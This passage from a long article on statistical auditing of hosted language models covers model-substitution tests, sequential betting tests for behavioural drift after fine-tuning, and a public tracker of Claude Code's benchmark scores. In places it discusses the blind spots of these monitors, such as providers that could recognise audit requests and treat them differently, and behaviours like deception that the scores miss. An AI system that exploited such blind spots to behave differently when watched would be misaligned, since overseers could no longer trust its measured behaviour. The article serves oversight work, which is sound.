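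In all these cases the test is working correctly, because the distributions do differ. More data makes the problem worse. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares the tools that models choose, uses a kernel that detects any difference, given enough samples. An honest provider whose set-up differs even slightly from the reference would pass only if the auditor's sample was small.

### Measuring how surprising an answer is

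*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for a provider that answers most requests with the advertised model and a small share with a cheaper one. The null hypothesis is that some legitimate configuration of the advertised model produced all the answers. There are 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. They include various temperatures, rules that exclude unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights.

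The endpoint only has to return text, but the auditor needs a local copy of the model, so the method is limited to open-weight models. The auditor runs each returned answer through the local copy and computes the surprisal of every token, $s_t(T) = -\log q_{t,T}(y_t)$, where $q_{t,T}$ is the model's probability distribution at position $t$ and temperature $T$. If $H_t(T)$ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that position and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ is its variance, the standardised excess surprisal of an answer with $L$ tokens is

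$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Subtracting $H_t$ matters because some answers are hard to predict whichever model writes them. A poem contains many improbable words even when it comes from the right model. The score is high only if an answer is more surprising than the model's own answers would typically be at the same points.

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. It would pick the unlikely token three times on average. An answer with exactly three unlikely tokens has a $z$ of 0, and an answer with eight has a $z$ of 3.04.

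The next step finds the temperature at which the $N$ answers in the batch look most normal as a group:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

If the provider runs the model at a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all the answers tend to look slightly too surprising, and raising $T$ in the calculation corrects them all. If 20 of 200 answers come from another model, those 20 may look far too surprising while the other 180 look normal. No single temperature suits both groups, and the fitted temperature stays close to the one that suits the majority. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the answers moved the fitted temperature only from 0.498 to 0.567.

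The test then counts the answers for which $z(\hat T)$ is still above 3. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues simulated 2,000 honest audits for each legitimate configuration and found the count that 95% of them did not exceed. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers.

Other changes, such as a repetition penalty, don't act exactly like a change of temperature. The temperature fit absorbs part of their effect, and the threshold allows for the rest. Without the fit, the threshold had to be high enough for every temperature on the list, and the test's power to detect 10% substitution fell to zero in three of the four main experiments.

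### Twenty-six honest endpoints and six substitutes

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they judged honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. They sent two kinds of request. One limited answers to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and the other used the provider's default settings and allowed up to 400 tokens. They also collected answers from six possible substitute models, for a total of 143,955 responses. Each audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

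The table gives the highest false alarm rate among the honest endpoints and the power when 10% of the answers came from the main substitute. The main substitute for Qwen was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and for Gemma it was a cheaper model from the same family.

| Model and answer length | Highest false alarm rate | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
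| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and of another test, calibrated on the same list of configurations, had no power on the short answers. The MMD test detects partial substitution poorly even with only one reference. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that its power fell to about 5%, the rate expected from chance, when an 8-bit version supplied a fifth of the answers.

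The three weak results for API-TAIL all involved Qwen3.6-27B as the substitute, and one of them is hard to explain. On long answers, the test had 69% power when an independent provider hosted the model. When the developer's own platform hosted it, power was zero, and it never rose above 7% even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

These rates also depend on how the researchers built the test. They classified endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. If one of the 26 endpoints was secretly substituting a model and passed the audit, it would count as a correct result. The audits with substitution used artificial mixtures in which at most 25% of the answers were replaced, and the genuine answers came from a local copy with default settings. A complete swap shifts the whole batch, which the temperature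 fit tends to absorb, so detection may not keep improving as the substituted share approaches 100%.

At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, a weekly audit would produce three or four false alarms a year.

The results depend most on the list of legitimate configurations. Mei and colleagues included repetition penalties because they already knew that Qwen's developer used one. When they removed the penalties from the list, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Another provider documented that it added its own system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list included a default system prompt, but evidently not one with a similar effect.

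### Whether an endpoint still has the configuration that was evaluated

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Dan Ristea and Vasilios Mavroudis consider a stricter kind of sameness. They split any safety claim about a hosted model into two parts: that some configuration passed an evaluation, and that people who use the model's name today reach that configuration. They call a claim bound if the name leads to the same configuration wherever and whenever people will rely on the claim. Otherwise the claim is unbound, even if it was true of the system the evaluators tested.

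By this standard, an evaluation of one provider's endpoint doesn't automatically apply to another's, even if both providers are honest. The 17 Qwen endpoints count as one model under API-TAIL's null hypothesis, but they could be 17 different systems in a safety evaluation. A system prompt or a filter can change how often a model refuses dangerous requests without changing its weights.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the system fingerprint, the configuration code that OpenAI returned with each answer, was a stable identifier. Between March and May 2026, they sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, from the same account and with the same settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and its most common code came with only 7% to 19% of its answers. Even dated versions, which researchers commonly treat as fixed, varied this much.

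The experiment shows that the code can't serve as an identifier, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed a hundred times. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code means, and in Zhu and Zhang's tests such codes didn't predict stability. The paper's definition of stability also allows some tolerance, because a name becomes unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. Someone has to decide which differences are material, and API-TAIL's list of configurations is one way to do that.

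The strongest remedy Cai and colleagues discuss is attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs a record of the exact weights and software. In their tests with Llama 3 8B, such hardware reduced throughput by about 15% for a single request but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. Attestation would reveal every configuration change, including trivial ones, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

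Without that cooperation, an outsider has to infer changes from behaviour, as Leshin and colleagues do with the first-token fingerprints described earlier. At the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS) in May 2026, they reported a test on a local server in which their monitor took a fingerprint every hour while they made one change at a time. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgraded to a newer version, switched the serving software, reduced the weights to 8 bits, and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor detected the first four changes at the next fingerprint and the temperature change after 18 fingerprints. It raised no false alarms, though the paper doesn't state how many hours it ran without a change.

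Switching the serving software therefore set off the same alarm, just as quickly, as replacing the model with a competitor's. The alarm is useful to a customer who wants to know about every change, but it doesn't help identify a provider that is cheating.

Leshin and colleagues measure how far each provider's answers are from the pooled answers of all the others hosting the same model, then divide by the median distance. A ratio of 2 means a provider is twice as far from the rest as is typical. This method needs no official reference, but it measures agreement with the majority, so if most hosts compressed a model in the same way, the one that served it unaltered would stand out.

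### Which differences should raise an alarm

Researchers disagree about what to do with differences that come from ordinary deployment. Gao and colleagues object to secrecy more than to the changes. Customers assume that a hosted model is equivalent to the original, yet at the time only two of the nine providers disclosed anything that would alter its answers. On this view, which Chauvin and colleagues share, any systematic difference matters, whether or not anyone meant to cheat, so the auditor doesn't have to judge which differences are legitimate.

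Fang and colleagues give priority to avoiding false accusations. They treat an endpoint as the same as the reference if its behaviour stays within the variation measured in the reference itself across reasonable settings. Their method uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the reference model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models tend to answer differently. In the trials where Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of 30 genuine endpoints, this method flagged none and caught all 60 substitutions. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints run by resellers, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Answers from one reseller's Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference's on 47.9% of the questions, while the reference's own answers differed from each other on 4.3%. Settings hardly affect the recall of such facts, which makes the method robust but also means it would probably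 miss a new system prompt that changed which requests the model refuses.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) defines the target even more narrowly. It excludes changes in temperature, decoding and reasoning effort because they bring no extra profit to a reseller who charges by the token. Profit may be a sensible test of the reseller's intent, but it is a poor guide to how a change affects customers. A customer whose model reasons less than it did last month gets worse answers even if the reseller gains nothing.

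Auditors can resolve part of the disagreement by choosing a score that suits their question. Tian sent the same conversation to the official model and the suspect endpoint at about the same time, and ranked the suspect reply among the official ones. When the score came from a classifier trained to recognise which model wrote a text, changes in temperature, precision or system prompt triggered an alarm in 0% to 14% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% by chance alone. When the score was based on the text's probability under the official model, a change of temperature triggered an alarm in every session. An auditor could use the first score to look for a swapped model and the second to check whether the endpoint still runs exactly as promised.

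The two kinds of alarm also call for different responses. A strict alarm is a good reason to repeat a safety evaluation, which costs money but involves no accusation. An accusation of fraud needs a test that allows for every honest explanation, and each configuration added to the null hypothesis can make real substitution harder to detect. Providers could reduce this problem by publishing their temperature, penalties and system prompts, because an auditor could then test each endpoint against its published configuration instead of against 16 to 19 possibilities.

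## A test that can run continuously: toxicity and translation after fine-tuning

A safety evaluation measures particular behaviours, such as how often a model writes toxic text. To find out whether the results still hold, an auditor needs to test the same behaviours again, preferably without repeating the whole evaluation. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this task, which it calls behavioural shift auditing. The auditor can check the test after every batch of answers and stop at any time.

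A baseline model and the model being tested answer the same prompts. A scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of its toxicity, and the test compares the two distributions as scores come in. Richter and colleagues have in mind a developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning a model for one task has changed its behaviour elsewhere, and a regulator who has certified a model and can reach the public version only through an API.

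### Repeated looks at a p-value

An auditor who pays for every answer would like to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Doing this with an ordinary p-value inflates the false alarm rate, as hourly testing does, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. The rate stays at 5% only if the auditor chooses the sample size in advance and looks once. With normally distributed data, an auditor who tests all the answers so far after each of ten equal batches has a 19% chance of a false alarm. With 100 batches, the chance is 37%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a test repeated this way indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model.

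*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on a language model that grades other models' answers. A common way to monitor such a grader is to test, after every new score, whether its recent average differs from its normal one. On streams of scores in which nothing had changed, this procedure raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

### A bet against "no change"

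The remedy comes from a branch of statistics called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of wealth and, before each new pair of answers, bets that the two models differ. The bets are fair if the models do not differ, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

Suppose the baseline model gives toxic answers 10% of the time and the current model 30% of the time, independently of each other. The bettor stakes 40% of their wealth that, when only one of the two answers is toxic, it will be the current model's. Their wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the current model's answer is toxic, by 0.6 if only the baseline's is, and stays the same otherwise. For an unchanged model, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow.

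If the first three mismatches go the bettor's way, the wealth rises to 1.4, 1.96 and 2.74. A loss on the fourth takes it down to 1.65. After 12 wins and 2 losses it stands at

$$1.4^{12}\times 0.6^{2} = 20.4$$

and the alarm goes off, because the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 1/0.05 = 20. Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that if nothing has changed, the wealth $W_t$ will probably never get that far:

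$$P\left(\sup_{t\ge 0} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

This is because a bettor who stops on reaching 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were greater than 1 in 20, the expected wealth would be greater than 1. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks it.

Running the test continuously makes it somewhat stricter. An auditor who looked only once, after exactly 14 mismatches, could report a change if 11 of them went against the current model, but the bettor needs 12. If the true rates are 10% and 30%, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by an average of 0.055 per prompt and reaches the threshold after roughly 55 prompts.

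A bad choice of stake can ruin the test's power, though it can't cause extra false alarms. A bettor who staked 95% each time would tend to go broke even though the current model is three times as toxic. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) uses such bets to check whether resellers deliver the reasoning effort they charge for. It avoids having to choose one stake by dividing the starting unit among many stakes and adding up the results.

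The number of prompts the test needs depends on the size of the change. In a simulation from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, another model supplied 30% of an endpoint's answers. A betting test stopped after an average of about 28 queries when that model was a different size from the same family, and about 68 when it was unrelated. When the only difference was a slight change in temperature, the test raised an alarm within 200 queries less than 1% of the time.

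### Letting a network place the bets

Richter and colleagues replace the fixed stake with a small neural network $\phi$. After each batch, it trains on all the scores so far, so that it gives high values to scores typical of the baseline and low values to scores typical of the current model. If $b_i$ and $b'_i$ are the baseline's and the current model's scores on prompt $i$, a new batch of $n$ prompts changes the wealth to

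$$W_t = W_{t-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\phi_{t-1}(b_i)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_i)\big)$$

The values of $\phi$ must stay between −½ and ½, which keeps the wealth positive. The earlier example corresponds to a $\phi$ of 0.2 for harmless answers and −0.2 for toxic ones. A network can also learn to bet on subtler differences, such as the current model giving more scores at both extremes while the average stays the same. Each bet is fixed before the new scores arrive, so the false alarm guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are useless.

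### Undoing the safety training of three models

For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues took three small open models from 2023 and 2024, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B. They fine-tuned each on unsafe answers to undo its safety training, and saved ten versions along the way. They prompted the models with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and scored the answers for toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. They tested each version against the original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts each time. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Detecting versions further from the original took fewer prompts, typically hundreds.

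To count false alarms, they compared each model with itself. Each of the three original models had 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. Llama 3 set off one false alarm and the other two set off none. Ten fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 set off two more in 240 runs. The total of 3 false alarms in 312 runs, about 1%, is well below the 5% limit. This is expected, because the limit also covers false alarms that would occur after the 4,000th prompt.

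Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch and report that its false alarm rate rose above 5% for two of the three models. The evidence is thin, since each of those rates comes from 2 false alarms in 24 runs. Four false alarms in 72 runs is surprisingly few for a test repeated up to 160 times, probably because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than the independent samples the test assumes. Li's 75% is much better evidence of the danger of repeating an ordinary test.

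Choosing prompts carefully could reduce the number of queries the betting test needs, but Richter and colleagues left this for later work. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) does it in an audit that checks whether a model has been swapped for a cheaper one. The audit sends prompts more often if they have produced winning bets so far, which saves up to 61% of the queries.

### Ignoring small shifts

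An auditor may not want an alarm for every detectable change. The tolerance parameter $\epsilon$ changes the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a difference of at most $\epsilon$", where the difference is the largest average payoff that any allowed network could achieve:

$$D = \sup_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b)-\phi(b')\big]$$

The test then divides every factor in the wealth formula by $e^{\epsilon}$. If $D$ is at most $\epsilon$, the average factor before this division is at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the expected wealth still can't grow. At a tolerance of 0.0038, the repeated division reduces the wealth by a factor of about 2,000 over 2,000 prompts. At 0.076, the same reduction takes only 100 prompts.

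Those were the lowest and highest tolerances in an experiment with five versions of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different mixture of ordinary tasks such as mathematics, translation and writing code. All five became more toxic. The lowest tolerance was the distance produced by changing only the original model's sampling settings, and at that tolerance the test detected all five versions in every run. The most toxic version was fine-tuned to describe code, spot stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less, which is a good reason to test models even after fine-tuning that looks harmless.

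But the tolerance is hard to set, because $D$ has no everyday meaning and the researchers could only estimate it. For two heavily fine-tuned versions, the estimate kept rising as the network got more data, until the dataset ran out. For one of the five versions, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that were supposedly above the true distance. That could be due to chance, or the estimated distance could have been too low.

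The test can also miss shifts slightly above the tolerance, because a bettor cannot always profit when $D$ is greater than $\epsilon$, contrary to what Richter and colleagues argue. In the example with toxicity rates of 10% and 30%, and $\phi$ limited to ±0.2, $D$ is 0.08 but the logarithm of the wealth grows by only 0.055 per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.06, the fees would exceed the winnings and the alarm would probably never sound. In their formal proof of eventual detection, Richter and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the wealth grows fast enough.

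### Translation with small and large models

The translation experiment used BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference translation. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 0.168 to 0.177, and the researchers used the distance between these two conditions, 0.0072, as the tolerance. They then compared Llama without the examples to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that averaged 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

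With larger models, the test detected nothing in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's average from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was 0.0604, eight times higher. Aya-23-35B, another developer's model, averaged 0.123, only slightly more than Llama with examples, so replacing Llama with it counted as an acceptable change under that tolerance.

Oddly, the large Llama's average score was less than half the small one's. Richter and colleagues mention that Llama models sometimes misread the instructions or added unnecessary English text, which lowers BLEU even when the translation is good. An alarm from this test could therefore mean that a model had started adding more unnecessary text, even if its translations were no worse.

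### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley charts

All these experiments compared two models that differed from the first prompt. A deployed model may change only after months of normal behaviour, and by then the bettor may be nearly bankrupt. In the earlier example, if both models are toxic 10% of the time for 1,000 prompts and the bettor keeps staking 40%, it will typically have less than a millionth of a unit left. If the current model's rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 340 prompts instead of 55. Richter and colleagues' network would learn to bet less while the models behaved alike, but it trains on all earlier pairs, so those from before the change would slow its response.

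Factories have dealt with late changes since the 1950s by using CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts. For each reading $x_t$, the chart adds the amount by which it exceeds the normal average $\mu_0$ plus an allowance $k$, and it starts again from zero whenever the sum would become negative:

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\ C_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k\big)$$

An alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A long quiet period therefore can't build up a deficit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, apply the same idea to betting. If $S_t$ is the latest factor, the wealth becomes

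$$W_t = S_t\cdot\max(W_{t-1},\,1)$$

so a bettor who falls below one unit gets a fresh one. These gifts break Ville's guarantee. What remains is a limit on the average run length, the average number of readings before a false alarm, which is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 20, which gave a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm before, now guarantees only 20 prompts between false alarms on average. To guarantee 10,000, the threshold has to be 10,000, and the example's jump in toxicity then takes up to about 170 prompts to detect, whenever it happens.

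Such a chart will eventually raise a false alarm, often well before the average run length. In a worked example from SigmaXL, a statistics software company, a CUSUM chart has an average run length of about 370 readings, but half of its false alarms come within the first 255.

In return, detection is faster. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of guarantee on three datasets, using the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a close relative of CUSUM. The monitor took 116 to 190 readings to detect a harmful change when its chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%, and 102 to 156 when its average run length was at least 20,000.

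The Page-Hinkley chart is a CUSUM chart for cases where nobody knows the normal average. It uses the average of all readings so far, $\bar x_t$, and a slack $\delta$:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + x_t - \bar x_t - \delta, \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t - \min_{s\le t} m_s > \lambda$$

After a change, the running average gradually moves toward the new level, which makes the change harder for the chart to detect. Suppose a model's average toxicity rises from 0.07 to 0.11 after 1,000 answers. CapyMOA, an open-source library for data streams, uses $\delta = 0.005$ and $\lambda = 50$ by default. With these settings, the statistic would on average peak below the alarm threshold of 50 and then fall, so the alarm might never sound. Such defaults need adjusting to the scale of the score.

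Even a well-adjusted chart can miss subtle drift. Li set a Page-Hinkley chart's limit using 60 streams without drift, aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of them. Li then switched the grading model from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded slightly more leniently. The chart detected the switch in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, while a betting test on the same scores detected it in 97% and 83%.

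### When the users' requests change too

Richter and colleagues' test doesn't raise false alarms when the prompts change, because both models answer the same ones. But it needs a baseline answer to every new prompt, and an outside auditor usually loses access to the old model once the provider replaces it. Any answers the auditor saved cover only the prompts used to collect them. Several recent monitors therefore use only live traffic, where the requests may change as well as the model.

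Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the average error stays below a limit $r$, and leave open what else may change. If $z_i$ is the error on case $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, the wealth is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i - r)\big)$$

As long as the expected error is at most $r$, the expected wealth doesn't grow, however much the inputs shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly aims to raise an alarm only when the error has risen by more than a tolerated amount.

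WATCH, a monitor by Prinster and colleagues, tries to adapt to changes in the inputs before raising an alarm. A second monitor tracks only the inputs, and when these shift, the main one reweights its old data to resemble the new. In a test on images, WATCH raised no alarm when some images became moderately brighter, but did when many became much brighter. If both monitors detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data for WATCH to adapt. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. WATCH and the method of Timans and colleagues both need the correct answer after each prediction, which is feasible for a model that forecasts medical costs but rarely for a chatbot.

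*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no correct answers. Its bettor compares each new text with a small set from before deployment and updates its guess about what has changed. The guarantee on average run length is exact only as that set becomes very large, but 30 texts were enough in their experiments. They tested the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known update. All the monitors that learned what to measure detected the update much sooner than those with a fixed measure. One version, which phrases its guesses as yes-or-no questions, showed that clinicians less often had to restructure the notes or delete irrelevant material after the update. The method reacts to any shift in the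 notes, so a change in clinicians' editing habits could also trigger an alarm.

### What the score leaves out

A score can also drift because the grader has changed. Richter and colleagues' design largely avoids this, since the same classifier scores both models' answers at the same time. If the baseline scores were stored instead, an unannounced update to the classifier would look like a change in the model. Li has the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated, because only a change in the grader can move those scores. This works only if the re-scoring is frequent enough. When the set contained 50 answers and the grader re-scored only one for every 20 new items, Li's system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 grader changes to the product.

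Even with a stable grader, the test detects only changes in the distribution of scores. If a model stops insulting one group of users and starts insulting another equally often, the toxicity scores have the same distribution as before. The network receives only the scores, not the prompts, so the test can't detect the change. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find backdoors. They add that nobody yet has a reliable score for some of the most important behaviours, such as deception or deliberate underperformance.

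Scoring more behaviours takes few extra prompts, although it doesn't help detect changes in traits that nobody thought to score. An auditor can divide the starting stake of 1 among ten bettors, each watching a different behaviour, and still raise the alarm when their total reaches 20. A bettor who has to reach 20 alone must then multiply the initial stake by 200 instead of 20, which takes about 40 extra prompts in the example with toxicity rates of 10% and 30%.

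## A public daily test of Claude Code and its alarm of January 2026

Without access to the old model, customers of a commercial product can only compare new results with stored ones. MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the AI developers, has published such comparisons since at least January 2026. It tests Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models write, edit and run software on a programmer's computer.

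Every day, MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark in which an AI agent must change the code of a real software project so that it passes a set of tests. The score is the share of tasks completed. feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code with the most capable model. The tracker therefore measures the model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. Users get the same combination, but a fall in the score can come from either the model or the harness.

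In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over the previous 30 days, against a baseline of 58%, and marked the drop as statistically significant. It did not mark the past week's score or the latest day's score of 50% as significant, since both came from smaller samples. The result set off a long argument on Hacker News, and the website frontpage has a copy of it.

### What 50 tasks a day can detect

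MarginLab treats each task as an independent trial that succeeds with probability $p$. If $n$ runs produce the score and the baseline is known exactly, a change is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a baseline of 58%, this gives the following thresholds. The last column shows the minimum detectable drift at 80% power.

| Period | Runs | Threshold | Minimum detectable drift |
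|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | ±13.7 points | 19.5 points |
| Week | 350 | ±5.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Month | 1,500 | ±2.5 points | 3.6 points |

An unchanged agent would score 50% or lower about one day in six, so the latest day's result was almost no evidence of a change. The monthly fall of 4 points was well past its threshold, with a p-value of about 0.2%.

That p-value assumes that the true baseline was exactly 58%. Several commenters objected that the baseline also has measurement error. If it also came from 1,500 runs, the monthly threshold rises to 3.5 points and the p-value to about 2.7%. If it came from a single week, the threshold is 5.7 points and the fall is not significant. One commenter noticed that the graph began on 8 January, although the model tested, Opus 4.5, had come out in November. If MarginLab took its baseline from a short period when the model happened to score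 well, ordinary results afterwards would look like a decline. And if testing only began on 8 January, the "30 days" contained at most 22 days of data.

The tracker also has three chances a day to raise an alarm, one for each period. Even with an unchanged agent and a perfect baseline, it would wrongly flag each period on about 18 days a year. The false monthly alarms would cluster, because consecutive 30-day windows share 29 days. Even if MarginLab checked the monthly figure only 12 times a year, at the end of each 30-day period, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in that year.

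The thresholds may also be too cautious, because MarginLab appears to repeat the same 50 tasks, and some are probably so easy or so hard that their results hardly ever change. Suppose Claude Code always completes 20 tasks, never completes 12, and has an even chance on the other 18. Its average is still 58%, but only those 18 tasks add noise. The daily threshold then falls from 13.7 points to 8.3, and the monthly one from 2.5 to 1.5. MarginLab could calculate the true noise floor from its results for each task, provided that conditions on a given day, such as a busy server, don't shift the results of many tasks in the same direction.

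Overall, the January alarm was reasonable grounds for suspicion, but how strong it was depends on how MarginLab measured the baseline.

### More tasks and more runs

Ofir Press, who co-authored a similar earlier benchmark called SWE-bench, thought that much of the movement in the score could come from running so few tasks only once a day. Press would use 300 tasks and run each five or ten times a day. One day's 1,500 to 3,000 runs would then provide as much data as one or two months of MarginLab's testing. Running the tasks several times a day could also show whether the agent does worse at busy hours, as many users suspect.

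Adding different tasks can reveal problems that repeating the same ones would miss. If an update damages only the agent's handling of databases, and none of the 50 tasks involves a database, the damage won't affect the score however often MarginLab runs them.

Press also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Others replied that if Claude Code gets worse under load, a tracker should measure that instead of averaging it away. One commenter suggested, rightly I think, that a tracker should count a silent switch to a weaker set-up but not an "overloaded" message, since a real user would wait and try again.

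Cost is the obstacle to a larger test. About three weeks before the alarm, a Hacker News commenter asked whether 50 tasks a day were enough. The tracker's maker replied that the daily figures were "not super useful at the moment", that the weekly ones were more sensitive, and that larger samples were expensive. A day's run would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, but MarginLab avoided most of this by using a $200-a-month subscription.

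At those API prices, one run of one task costs $2 to $3, so Press's design would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day, or more than a million dollars a year. The one-letter probe described earlier costs 14 cents a year, but it can't show whether an agent completes fewer tasks. Press suggested asking AI developers for free credits, which they sometimes give to popular benchmarks. Other commenters pointed out that the developer would then know which requests came from the tester and could give them special treatment.

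### The fault of 26 to 28 January

Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote in the discussion that a change on 26 January had introduced a fault in the harness and that the team had reversed the change on 28 January. The post did not explain what the fault did or how much it affected performance.

This doesn't confirm the alarm, because the fault was too brief to explain a 4-point fall in the 30-day average. Such a fall requires the daily scores to drop by a total of 120 points. If the fault affected two daily runs, each would have had to score 60 points below the baseline of 58%, which is impossible, and if it affected three, each would have had to score 18%. The only daily score that commenters quoted was 50%.

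Three days at 50% would have lowered the monthly average by only 0.8 points. The remaining 3.2 points would have exceeded the 2.5-point threshold, so the tracker would probably have raised the alarm without the fault. Even if the record was only 22 days long, three bad days would have needed scores of about 29% to account for the whole drop. The alarm and the confirmed fault were therefore probably separate events that became public in the same week, although the fault may have contributed a little.

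Nobody has established what caused the rest of the fall. It could be due to a baseline that was high by chance, or to earlier releases of Claude Code, since the tracker always installs the newest one. Some users had already complained about version 2.0.76 and gone back to 2.0.62. Others suspected that Anthropic was saving money by storing the model's weights less precisely, but a badly worded instruction in the harness could lower the pass rate in the same way.

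Two controls proposed in the thread would help. MarginLab could run an old version of Claude Code alongside the new one, with the same model. If only the new version's score fell, the cause would be the harness, while a fall in both would point to the model or the servers. MarginLab could also run the same tasks with an open-weight model on unchanged hardware to measure how much the score drifts when neither the model nor the hardware changes. Each control would roughly double the number of runs.

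Someone also asked whether Anthropic tested for such problems internally. Thariq replied that it did, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many tasks, and improving one behaviour can make another worse. The team had since added tests to catch this fault.

### A "Nominal" reading in April

MarginLab continued the tracker with the next model, Opus 4.6. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* (2026) gives the thresholds as 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for a month's 1,400. At a pass rate near 55%, the formula above gives the same daily threshold, but 5.2 for the week and 2.6 for the month. Unless MarginLab had a reason to calculate these two differently, the monthly test would raise false alarms about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

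By then the tracker also showed the cost, the running time, and the number of tokens and tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command). These can reveal a change that doesn't affect the pass rate, such as the agent taking twice as many steps to complete the same tasks.

In early April, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless. In a Hacker News thread of 6 April, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff agreed but noted that MarginLab's tracker read "Nominal". Anthropic later confirmed that it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April, so the tracker was showing no alarm more than a month after the change.

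The simplest explanation is that the change had little effect on these tasks. A month of testing has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.6 points, but it would miss a fall of 2 points more often than not. Benchmark tasks also have clear descriptions and definite tests of success, whereas many of the complaints concerned long sessions in which the agent ignored instructions or chose a crude fix. Less reasoning should have reduced the number of tokens the agent produced, so the tracker's newer measurements might have shown the change more clearly.

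Another commenter suspected that Anthropic could recognise benchmark requests and give them full reasoning. There is no evidence that it did. MarginLab uses an ordinary subscription, which makes its requests look more like a customer's, but a fixed set of public tasks sent every day would not be hard to identify.

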